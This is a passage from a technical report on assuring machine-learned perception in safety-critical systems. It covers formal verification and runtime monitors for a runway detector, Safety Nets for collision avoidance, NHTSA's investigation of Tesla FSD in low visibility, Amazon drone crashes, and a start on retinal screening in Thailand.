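Conformal prediction bounds how often bounding boxes fail across many images, whereas formal verification proves that no change to a given image within stated limits can make the detector fail on it. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) applies formal verification to runway bounding boxes, using a method known as VerifIoU.

The proof replaces each pixel value with an interval and calculates bounds on the network's output. For example, if one unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Repeating this through every layer gives an interval for each of the four coordinates of the box. However, simple interval arithmetic treats quantities as independent even when they depend on the same pixel. It calculates that a −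 a lies between −0.2 and 0.2, although the answer is always zero. Over several layers, such overestimates can grow until the intervals are too wide to be useful. More careful methods account for some of these dependencies but take more computing time.

Cohen and colleagues added a second step, which finds the smallest overlap (IoU) between the true box and any box that the intervals allow. The overlap increases whenever a coordinate moves closer to its true value, so the worst box must have every coordinate at one end of its interval. With four coordinates, there are only 16 such boxes to check. The detector passes the test for an image if the smallest IoU is at least 50%.

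The tested network has three convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. It takes images of 256 by 256 pixels and returns a single box. The test images were 40 synthetic views of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away. The table gives the share of boxes that the best combination of methods could certify.

| Change to the image | Size of change | Certified |
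|---|---|---|
| Separate noise in every pixel | 0.0004 | 97.2% |
| | 0.0006 | 75.0% |
| | 0.0008 | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 94.4% |
| | 0.006 | 86.1% |
| | 0.008 | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 82.5% |
| | 0.02 | 58.8% |
| | 0.03 | 38.1% |

The share of boxes certified depended as much on the method of calculation as on the network. For noise of 0.0004, using simple interval arithmetic in the second step reduced that share from 97.2% to 25.0%, and using it in the first step reduced it to zero. An uncertified box may therefore still be stable, because the calculated intervals may have been too wide to prove it.

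These changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step in an ordinary image with 256 levels of brightness is about 0.004. The noise in the table is at most a fifth of a step, too small for such an image to record, and the brightness changes are one or two steps. Haze, low sun or a different camera can change most pixels by dozens of steps, in patterns that none of the three tests covers. The proof can establish that invisible changes don't disturb the box, which is useful because faint noise was enough to make YOLO v4 label a street sign as a traffic light.

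Cohen and colleagues combined their results with those of another group, which had verified a network for the next stage of the landing system. To certify every image, they could allow noise of 0.0002 in the detector but only 0.00000001 in the other network, so the smaller limit applies to the whole system. They also found that the detector was less stable when the runway was far away and occupied few pixels.

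Size is the main obstacle to further verification. Cohen and colleagues leave detectors such as YOLO, the kind used in the LARD studies, to future work. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) faced the same difficulty with a prototype Airbus network that identifies objects on runways. The study reduced the number of calculations by relying on the fact that a proof for a large change also covers every smaller change of the same kind. It left the verification of larger networks and sharper images to future work.

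### A problem small enough to check completely

Developers can prove much more about a network when it has only a few inputs, as in collision avoidance. ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of other aircraft and recommend a manoeuvre, takes its advice from a table computed in advance. The raw table needs hundreds of gigabytes, while a modern flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore train small networks to reproduce the table, but a wrong answer from a network could send an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

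Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied two simplified open-source versions, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. The version for turns has 40 networks, each with three inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and its relative heading. Dividing these inputs into 32, 41 and 41 values gives 53,792 combinations per network. The version for climbs and descents has nine networks, each with four inputs and about 4.05 million combinations.

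There were few enough combinations for the researchers to test them all. They trained each network on the complete table, tested it on the same table and stored the correct answer for every combination it got wrong. Testing on training data is valid here, though normally a serious mistake, because the network will never receive an input outside the table, so the generalisation gap is zero. In operation, software rounds the aircraft's situation to the nearest listed combination, then uses the stored correction if there is one and the network's answer if there isn't. The network and its stored corrections together form a Safety Net.

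The networks for turns were right on 99.65% of combinations, and those for climbs and descents on 97.77%. Including the corrections, the system for turns took 4.8 mebibytes and the one for climbs and descents took 223, compared with at least 4,096 for a reduced version of the original table. In the system for climbs and descents, the corrections for about 2% of the combinations took up more than 99% of the space, though Christensen and colleagues estimate that better storage would shrink that system to about 20 mebibytes.

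The guarantee covers only the listed combinations. Inputs that fall between them are rounded, whereas the original system interpolates. An earlier Safety Net proved agreement over continuous ranges of input, but only with both aircraft at constant speed and at one value of the time to closest approach. The simplified systems also leave out much of the real problem. In the one for turns, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of conditions would multiply the number of combinations by about 30 for the vertical system and by more than 20,000 for the horizontal one. The guarantee also assumes that the table gives good advice and that the sensors report the other aircraft's position correctly.

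This method can't be applied to camera images. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than 470,000 digits. A Safety Net also needs the correct answer for every input, and nobody has a table of those answers for images, so faster computers wouldn't be enough.

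## Runtime monitors for a runway detector

Nobody can test a runway detector on every possible image, but a runtime monitor can check each image as it arrives and discard the detector's answer if something looks wrong. According to Valentin and colleagues, EASA's guidance lists three things to monitor: the network's input, output and internal representation of the scene. In April 2026, Dario and colleagues measured how much such monitors help a detector trained on the first LARD collection, and how many good detections they discard.

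### Three checks in a row

The detector was YOLOv5-n, a reduced version of a standard network that runs fast enough for live video. Dario and colleagues fine-tuned it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, all seen from inside the approach cone. They then added three monitors in series, and the system discards the detection if any monitor rejects the image.

The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's distance, its vertical and sideways angles to the runway, and its roll, pitch and yaw with the limits of the approach cone. It doesn't use the image. The ODD also requires clear daylight, but the monitor can't check for it because the LARD images have no record of the weather. In flight, the position would come from a sensor such as GPS. Relying on GPS would be a drawback for a product like Daedalean's landing aid, which is also meant to work when GPS is jammed.

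The input monitor checks for out-of-distribution images by calculating four properties of each image: brightness, saturation (how strong the colours are), entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edge detail. For each property, Dario and colleagues fitted a curve to the values in the training images and set limits to exclude the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any property falls outside its limits.

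The internal monitor runs after the detector. For each box the detector draws, its last layer before the output produces a list of numbers called logits. Dario and colleagues recorded the logits of correct detections in the training images, sorted them into groups, and stored the range of each logit in each group. The monitor accepts a new detection if all its logits fall within the ranges of at least one group. If a group's ranges are 2 to 3 for the first logit and 5 to 6 for the second, a detection with the values 2.5 and 7 does not fit that group.

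Using only correct detections is a small improvement that Guérin and colleagues had tested on image classifiers. One of their networks misclassified just 127 of its 50,000 training images, but such images tend to be outliers that stretch the stored ranges. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors the monitor caught from 75% to 77%, and the share of justified rejections stayed at about 68%.

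### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

For a test set of n images, Dario and colleagues calculate three measures:

safety gain = (images the detector gets wrong and the monitor rejects) / n

residual hazard = (images the detector gets wrong and the monitor accepts) / n

availability cost = (images the detector gets right and the monitor rejects) / n

Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are all shares of the total number of images. The first two add up to the detector's error rate. An availability cost of 10% means the monitor rejects more than 10% of the correct detections, because the detector is not correct on every image.

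*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) introduced these measures in a broader form. Each prediction gets a safety score and a mission score based on everything that happens afterwards. Safety gain is the average safety score with the monitor minus the average without it. Residual hazard is the safety score with perfect perception minus the score with the monitor, and availability cost is the loss in mission score.

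The simpler version treats every error as equally dangerous, so an image counts as wrong whether the detector misses the runway or draws the box in the wrong place. These failures are very different for a crew, who would notice missing guidance but might not notice that guidance was misleading.

### Results on clean images

The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. In the table, the last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

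| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images accepted | Accepted images that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 79.5% | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Internal | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| ODD and input | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 65.1% | 19.5% |
| ODD and internal | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 72.3% | 17.6% |
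| Input and internal | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 72.7% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 17.7% |

(The paper also reports that the detector found 78.1% of the runways. Since every image contains one runway, at least 21.9% of the images must have been wrong, slightly more than the 20.2% in the table.)

Together, the three monitors roughly halved the residual hazard, but mostly by discarding images. They rejected 40.8% of the test set, including 39% of the images that the detector had handled correctly. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2% of all images without monitors, so a pilot who saw only the accepted detections would find them barely more trustworthy than before.

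Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would have left a residual hazard of 12.0% (0.592 × 20.2%). The monitors left 10.5%, so only 1.5 points of their 9.7-point safety gain came from detecting errors better than chance.

Most of that skill comes from the internal monitor. The detector was wrong on about 38% of the images this monitor rejected, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the input monitor. The detector was wrong on 20% of the whole test set, so on clean images the ODD and input monitors did not do measurably better than random rejection. Without the input monitor, the other two would have accepted 72.3% of the images instead of 59.2%, with about the same error rate on the accepted images.

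Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other because their combined safety gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, since the combined gain of three monitors that rejected images at random would also be close to the sum of their separate gains.

The input monitor rejected 19% of the test images, probably because its training images covered only 22 runways, too few to represent how much ordinary runways vary in appearance. If its limits exclude the outermost 1% of each property, it should reject at most about 4% of images like those in training, or 8% if the limits exclude 1% at each end.

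The internal monitor examines the logits behind each box, so it probably had nothing to check in images where the detector drew no box. The published detection rates imply that there were at least 224 such images, because the detector failed to match about 484 runways but drew only about 260 wrong boxes.

### Noise, blur and fog

Dario and colleagues then degraded every test image in five ways, each at three strengths. The recorded positions stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not react to the changes, and the team tested only the other two monitors. The table shows some of the results, with the last three columns again calculated from the published figures.

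| Condition | Detector wrong | Input monitor rejects | Wrong among images it accepts | Errors caught by internal monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20.2% | 19.1% | 19.9% | 20% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 40.0% | 25.5% | 21% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 78.6% | 29.0% | 22% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 22.6% | 27% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 40.6% | 16% |
| Strong frosted-glass blur | 40.7% | 71.7% | 43.8% | 20% |
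| Strong noise | 81.6% | 100% | none accepted | 6% |

Under strong noise, the input monitor's safety gain is 81.6% and its availability cost is 18.4%. These add up to 100%, which means the monitor rejected every image, so its residual hazard is zero. Rejecting every image is sensible when a detector is wrong four times in five, but it doesn't show that the monitor can separate good detections from bad ones.

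Of the images in heavy fog, the detector was still right on 71%, but the input monitor rejected about 95%, so an airline that wanted a landing aid for foggy days would get almost nothing from the system. Dario and colleagues consider such a high rejection rate acceptable because these conditions are rare. A better defence is that the ODD excludes fog, so the system shouldn't be operating in it anyway, and the input monitor is doing the weather check that the ODD monitor can't. But this check is unreliable, because the input monitor accepted 60% of the images in light fog.

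The input monitor failed on medium-strength frosted-glass blur. The detector's error rate had almost doubled, but the monitor rejected about as many blurred images as clean ones, and the detector was wrong slightly more often than average on the images the monitor accepted. This blur moves pixels around within small areas, which probably leaves the image's overall brightness, colour and entropy almost unchanged.

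### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

A network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that a monitor should reject inputs outside the network's model scope (the set of inputs it handles correctly) rather than inputs that look unfamiliar.

To test how much the difference matters, they simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which was possible because they had assembled the test images and knew which were unfamiliar. They tested it with 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered to fool the network, the detector missed more errors and rejected many images that the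 network had classified correctly.

One level of brightening cut the classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 55.2%, which means 630 errors on 10,000 original photographs and 4,480 on their brightened copies. A monitor that rejects exactly the brightened copies catches 88% of the errors but also rejects 5,520 correct answers. If only 5% of the images in service were brightened, the same monitor would catch 27% of the errors, because most of them would occur on ordinary photographs.

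Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether the goal was to recognise unfamiliar images or to catch errors, so the best monitor for the first might not be the best for the second. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's rejection threshold, uses only the second goal, judging monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions and accept correct ones.

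The results on clean runway images support this argument, since errors were hardly more common among the images that the input monitor rejected. But Dario and colleagues reasonably reply that an internal monitor relies on the same network it is meant to check. A disturbance that causes errors in the network can also cause errors in the monitor. Under strong noise, the internal monitor caught only 6% of the errors and rejected 46% of the correct detections, which is worse than choosing at random. The input monitor doesn't use the network, so the noise could not affect it in this way.

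They therefore recommend removing clearly abnormal images first and leaving the finer decisions to the internal monitor. This is compatible with the proposal by Guérin and colleagues, which concerns how to score a monitor, not which signals it may use. An input check can be worth including in a landing system, provided that its developers count both the errors it catches and the good detections it discards.

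### From single images to a whole approach

All these figures come from scoring each image separately, which can make a monitor look much better than it is. Guerin and colleagues showed this with a simulated car that brakes when a network detects a pedestrian in its path. Their monitor stopped the car if the image lost too much contrast or if a bounding box appeared too suddenly to be plausible. They ran the same scene 53 times with various disturbances, such as smoke, sun flare and noise.

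Measured frame by frame, the monitor had a residual hazard of 6.0% and an availability cost of 6.5%. Over whole drives, it prevented half of the accidents, but its availability cost was 80%. A single false alarm ended a drive, and each drive had up to 220 frames in which one could occur.

A landing system could react more gently by ignoring a rejected image and waiting for the next one. At ten images a second, the three runway monitors would let through about six a second on average, which is plenty if the rejections are scattered. But if they are bunched, about four approaches in ten could lose guidance completely. The runway experiment can't show which would happen, because its images are separate views rather than video. Bunching seems more likely, since an unusual landscape stays in view for minutes.

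Video would also allow better monitoring. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that reject objects which flicker in and out of successive frames. Such a check could catch a runway box that jumps between frames, but not one that is wrong in the same way throughout the approach.

### Better detectors and better monitors

The experiment was a limited test of monitoring. The detector was small, and Dario and colleagues required a 70% overlap where most studies require 50%. Some of the resulting errors might do little harm in a system that enlarges the box before searching for the runway's corners. The monitors were also deliberately simple. For example, the input monitor checks its four properties separately, so it can't detect an unusual combination of individually normal values. Dario and colleagues say availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

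A better detector alone would not solve the problem. Suppose that a larger network errs on only 2% of images, and that the monitors still catch 48% of errors and reject 39% of correct detections. The monitors would then discard about 39% of all images, and the error rate would fall from 2% across all images to 1.7% among those kept.

It is hard to tell from the literature whether better monitors exist. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues could not reach a definite conclusion about which detection methods work, because researchers evaluate them differently and the results conflict. In one earlier benchmark, several methods performed poorly even though their inventors had reported good results. Ferreira and colleagues see more promise in combining monitors of different kinds, including checks against a second camera or a laser scanner. Such checks work well for locating objects, which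 is what a runway detector does, but fog would also obscure a second camera's view.

Valentin and colleagues (May 2026) describe the newest monitor for this task. It records which of their runway network's 512 internal patterns are present in an image and uses 34 of them to assess whether the network has found enough of the runway's features to be trusted. About 78% of the 34 are "content", such as runway edges, rather than "style". Engineers can therefore inspect what the monitor relies on, which they can't easily do with stored ranges of logits.

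The monitor scored an AUROC of 0.96, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad input gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5. If the scores of good and bad inputs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.96 allows a threshold that catches about 89% of errors and rejects about 11% of correct detections. With a detector that errs on 20.2% of images, such a monitor would accept errors on 2.2% of all images (the residual hazard) and reject correct detections on 8.6% (the availability cost). The detector would be wrong on 3% of the accepted images.

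That would be a large improvement on 17.7%, but the score comes from an artificial dataset derived from LARD 2.0. The monitor also learned from labelled examples of good and bad inputs, so it may do worse in conditions those examples don't include. A direct comparison would need the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost on the same images. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reports all three, but for a road-traffic monitor made of fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. Even at the optimistic rate of 2.2%, the runway monitor would accept a wrong detection about every five seconds at ten images a second.

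### What happens after a rejection

A monitor makes an aircraft safer only if the crew or the software has a better option than using the output it rejects. Lohn raises this objection to relying on out-of-distribution detection. Detection helps when a person or another sensor can take over, but a car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger. He argues that such fallbacks become rarer as systems become more automated, which makes detection less useful. Without a fallback, the vehicle will act on the network's output even when the input is unfamiliar, so certifiers have to estimate how well the network performs on such inputs.

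The three measures show how good the fallback has to be. Suppose that it fails with probability q each time the system uses it, and treat each image as a separate decision. The total failure rate is then

residual hazard + q × (safety gain + availability cost)

With all three runway monitors, this rate is 10.5% + q × 40.8%, which is lower than the unmonitored rate of 20.2% only if q is below about 24%. A crew that can see the runway, or can climb away and try again, should easily keep q below that level.

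Guerin and colleagues tested a system for drone emergency landings in which one network proposes landing zones and a monitor rejects those that seem to contain roads or buildings. If no zone is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. When each zone was scored separately, the monitor had a safety gain of 80.5% and a residual hazard of 19.5%. When the score was based on where the drone would actually come down, the safety gain was only 10.8% and the residual hazard 21.2%. On some images, the monitor made the outcome worse by rejecting the only good zone.

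Ferreira and colleagues note that most research on monitors covers how to raise an alarm but not what should follow. The usual responses are emergency braking, which an aircraft in flight can't do, and handing control to a person, which is dangerous if there is little time to react. Software can sometimes repair the image instead, for example by removing haze, but the repaired image needs checking too.

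Climbing away gives a crew several minutes that a driver would not have. If a steep approach or brief glare caused the problem, the next attempt may well succeed. In lasting fog, the aircraft returns to the same conditions with less fuel, so the crew needs a radio landing aid or another airport within reach.

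## Failures in service in glare, fog and rain

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone. Tesla classes it as partial automation, so the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. If the system can no longer detect the road, the driver may have only seconds to do so. Since 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating how FSD behaves when glare, fog or dust degrades the camera images.

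### From four crashes to nine

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles, titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*. It lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of reduced visibility with FSD engaged. In one, the car hit and killed a pedestrian. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, that car was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s.

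On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the evaluation and opened an engineering analysis (EA26002), a stage that often comes shortly before a recall. The NHTSA summaries that closed the evaluation and opened the analysis are both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The investigation now covers 3,203,754 vehicles, including models up to 2026, and nine crashes. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

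In 2024, the alleged problem was that FSD failed to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026, the allegation was more specific, that the car failed to detect that its cameras were impaired and to warn the driver. NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect, and still calls it "alleged". It describes particular crashes and says the data "raise concerns" about the system in general.

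### What the car is supposed to notice

Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with radar. When Tesla began switching to cameras alone in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system through a software update. This runtime monitor should recognise when the cameras no longer give a good enough view and alert the driver in time to respond.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave for dropping radar. He wrote that cameras had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, adding more noise than useful information. He also argued that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be enough. The second argument is weakest in fog, where people also see badly. Fog and glare have little effect on radar, so it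 could have provided a more independent check on the cameras than a driver, because fog can impair the driver and the cameras at the same time (a common-cause failure).

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions, where the system either missed the problem or left the driver too little time to react. In each of those further crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so both its perception of the road and the monitor meant to catch perception failures had failed.

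The monitor may itself be a trained network. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for the training data of two versions of the monitor, called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and for the number of training, validation and test examples that show fog, glare or airborne dust. If Tesla trained the monitor on few examples of dust, the monitor could miss a dust cloud for the same reason the driving network misses the car inside it.

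NHTSA also asks for each version's counts of correct alerts, false alarms and missed cases, from which it could calculate how often the monitor fails on the test data. It asks about changes since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause. As with the runway monitors, a setting that produces fewer false alarms usually misses more real problems, and NHTSA asks Tesla to describe any such trade-off.

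### An update and three of the nine crashes

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and started developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. NHTSA gives these dates but does not say that the report prompted the update. A separate NHTSA investigation concerns delays in Tesla's crash reporting.

According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Jalopnik reported that it would have affected only three, which is firmer than NHTSA's wording. A crash might count as "affected" if the update would have given an alert half a second earlier, even if the crash still happened. Tesla's analysis identified no such benefit for the other six, and NHTSA's concern extends to the updated system. Nine crashes are too few to estimate how much the update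 helps in general. Even if they were a random sample of all such crashes, the share affected could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 70%.

In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it. It had also asked for details of "direct photon-counting", which Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call eliminates the degradation caused by glare, including test results and a list of the cars and software versions that use it. Even if the technique works as described, it would help less in thick fog, where little of the light from an obstacle reaches the camera.

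### Seconds between the alert and the crash

A warning helps only if the driver has time to act on it. The table lists the steps between a loss of visibility and the driver's response, what NHTSA has reported about each step, and some of what it asked Tesla in July.

| Step | What NHTSA reports | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility falls | Glare, fog or airborne dust impaired the cameras | How far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
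| The system notices | It missed the problem in some crashes | Time from when the obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it |
| The car warns the driver | The alert came too late in some crashes | Time from detection to alert, and from alert to disengagement |
| The driver understands | Some drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene | Research behind the design of the alerts |
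| The driver acts | No reaction times published | Tesla's data on driver reaction times |

To stop before an obstacle, a car needs a distance of at least

D = v · (t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + v² / 2a

where v is its speed, a is its braking deceleration, t₁ is the time the system takes to notice the problem, t₂ is the further time until the alert, and t₃ is the time the driver takes to brake. Suppose that the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. Braking takes 64 metres. If the three delays are 1, 0.5 and 3 seconds, the car covers another 135 metres before it starts to slow, so it needs about 200 metres in total.

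If the alert comes two seconds before impact, the obstacle is 60 metres away. Even a driver who braked instantly would hit it at about 28 km/h, and one who took nearly two seconds to brake would hit it at almost full speed.

Drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at 70 miles an hour when nothing urgent was happening. Participants took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which a car at that speed would travel about 60 to 800 metres. The longest times probably overstate the delay in an emergency, when people hurry, and an FSD driver should already be watching the road. But in fog, a driver who takes the wheel also has to find an obstacle that the cameras may have missed and decide whether to brake or steer.

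The form of the alert also affects how quickly drivers take over. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took over sooner when the request came as a sound or vibration than when it was only visual, and later when they were holding a device or looking at something else. According to NHTSA's letter, a 2024 update changed Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The studies suggest that removing the chime would tend to delay takeovers. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and any safety tests, but has not said that the change contributed to a crash.

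The car can also gain time by slowing down before it hands over control. With the same delays, it would need about 119 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, compared with 200 metres from 30 metres per second. The letter therefore asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers at or before disengagement.

### Tesla's position

Tesla says FSD manages most aspects of daily driving but requires the driver to pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites a Reuters report. On that view, the driver remains responsible even if no alert comes. This reasonably describes the driver's duty, but it doesn't settle whether the alerts give an attentive driver enough help.

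NHTSA is also examining what Tesla has led drivers to expect. In its letter, the agency lists 15 public statements and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. Tesla's website advertises that FSD "Drives for You", with a footnote in smaller print that active supervision is required. One Tesla post said that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When someone posted that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed these statements would have less reason to take over when fog appeared, though the statements are not evidence of how the cameras perform.

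During the first stage, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the related messages, tests and safety assessments. The title alone does not show what Tesla's engineers had concluded.

Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still under way.

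### Why nine crashes give no failure rate

NHTSA has published a count of crashes in fog, glare or dust but not the mileage driven in those conditions, so the crash rate in them can't be calculated from its data. Suppose that FSD drove a billion miles in total (an invented figure) while the nine crashes occurred. If 1% of those miles were in reduced visibility, the rate in such conditions would be nine crashes per 10 million miles, and if 0.1% were, it would be nine per million. Dividing by all billion miles instead would give nine per billion, which would make the system look 100 to 1,000 times safer than it was in reduced visibility.

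The mileage of Tesla's fleet shows that its cars have probably met many rare scenarios, but not that FSD handled them well. In a post that NHTSA's letter quotes, Tesla said that its cars worldwide cover half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, which is about 75 billion miles a year, and concluded that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. That figure isn't limited to FSD, and most of the driving presumably takes place in good visibility.

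In its letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by vehicle model and driving mode. This would separate FSD mileage from manual mileage, but would not show which miles were driven in fog or on which software version. The fatal crash happened before the period covered.

Tesla might use the cars' own records to estimate how long they drove in poor visibility. But if those records came from the degradation detection system, they would omit the periods the system failed to recognise. Matching each car's position and time to weather records would avoid this problem for widespread fog, though it could easily miss a brief dust cloud or low sun at the end of one street.

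The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. NHTSA has not estimated how many crashes are missing, or accused Tesla in these documents of hiding them.

Under a standing NHTSA order, carmakers must report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was active within 30 seconds of impact. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes reports in which Tesla had blacked out the account of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area (its operational design domain). Without those details, outside researchers can't sort the crashes by software version or check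 whether the system was being used within that area.

A Tesla struck a parked police car in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026, according to Digital Trends. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active at the moment of impact or established that poor visibility played any part, so the crash should not be counted as a perception failure in poor visibility.

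Crash counts measure how the car, its driver and the surrounding traffic perform together, so even a complete count would not give the monitor's failure rate. A missed detection causes no crash if the driver notices the fog unaided and takes over, or if the road ahead is empty. To measure the monitor alone, engineers would need a representative sample of drives in poor visibility, with independent labels for the moments when it should have given an alert.

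The nine crashes give NHTSA good reason to investigate, but we can't tell from them whether FSD is more or less safe than an ordinary driver in fog. That would require crash rates for both in similar fog and on similar roads.

They are also weak evidence about rain, because NHTSA defines reduced visibility in its letter as conditions the vehicle cannot clear, and gives general rain as an example of what windscreen wipers may clear.

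### Two delivery drones in Oregon

The official accident record differs from press reports that blamed rain for two crashes of Amazon delivery drones. On 16 December 2024, two MK30 drones were returning to land at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, one cut power to its propellers at a height of 217 feet and the other did the same four minutes later at 183 feet.

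The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US civil aviation accidents, found that the probable cause of one crash was "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the database entry, which does not mention rain, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) or a missing backup sensor.

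Bloomberg reported, based on other NTSB documents, that the update had made the lidar more easily confused by rain, so the drones' software registered that they had landed. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Three unnamed people said a backup landing sensor might have prevented the crashes, which Amazon disputes. Neither rain nor the lack of a backup sensor is therefore an established cause.

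The database entry does not mention a learned component either. Lidar can measure height from the time a pulse takes to return, without a neural network. The MK30 has a perception system that looks for clear landing spots in an emergency, but neither Bloomberg nor FLYING connects it with these crashes. OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), a machine-written entry in an incident database, calls the cause an "AI malfunction", which goes beyond the NTSB's finding.

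The drones are still a useful comparison because a software update can change a system's behaviour even in the same weather. Both aircraft crashed within minutes during tests of the new software, an example of the fleet-wide risk Lohn described. Tesla's cars also receive software updates, so FSD would need a separate failure rate for each version as well as for each kind of visibility.

Amazon paused its commercial flights in January 2025 and said that dust around its Phoenix operation could interfere with sensor readings, producing inaccurate altitude data in "extremely rare cases". The FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing systems on 12 March, and commercial deliveries resumed in April. Amazon did not give a number of flights against which to check the "extremely rare" claim. According to FLYING, Amazon's last published delivery total was just over 100, in 2023.

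## Eye screening in Thai clinics

When fog blocks a car's cameras, the driver may have only seconds to take over. Staff in an eye clinic have much longer to deal with an image that a network can't grade, but they still need another way to give the patient a result.

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness if it isn't found early. Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, but it had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. A Google neural network detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

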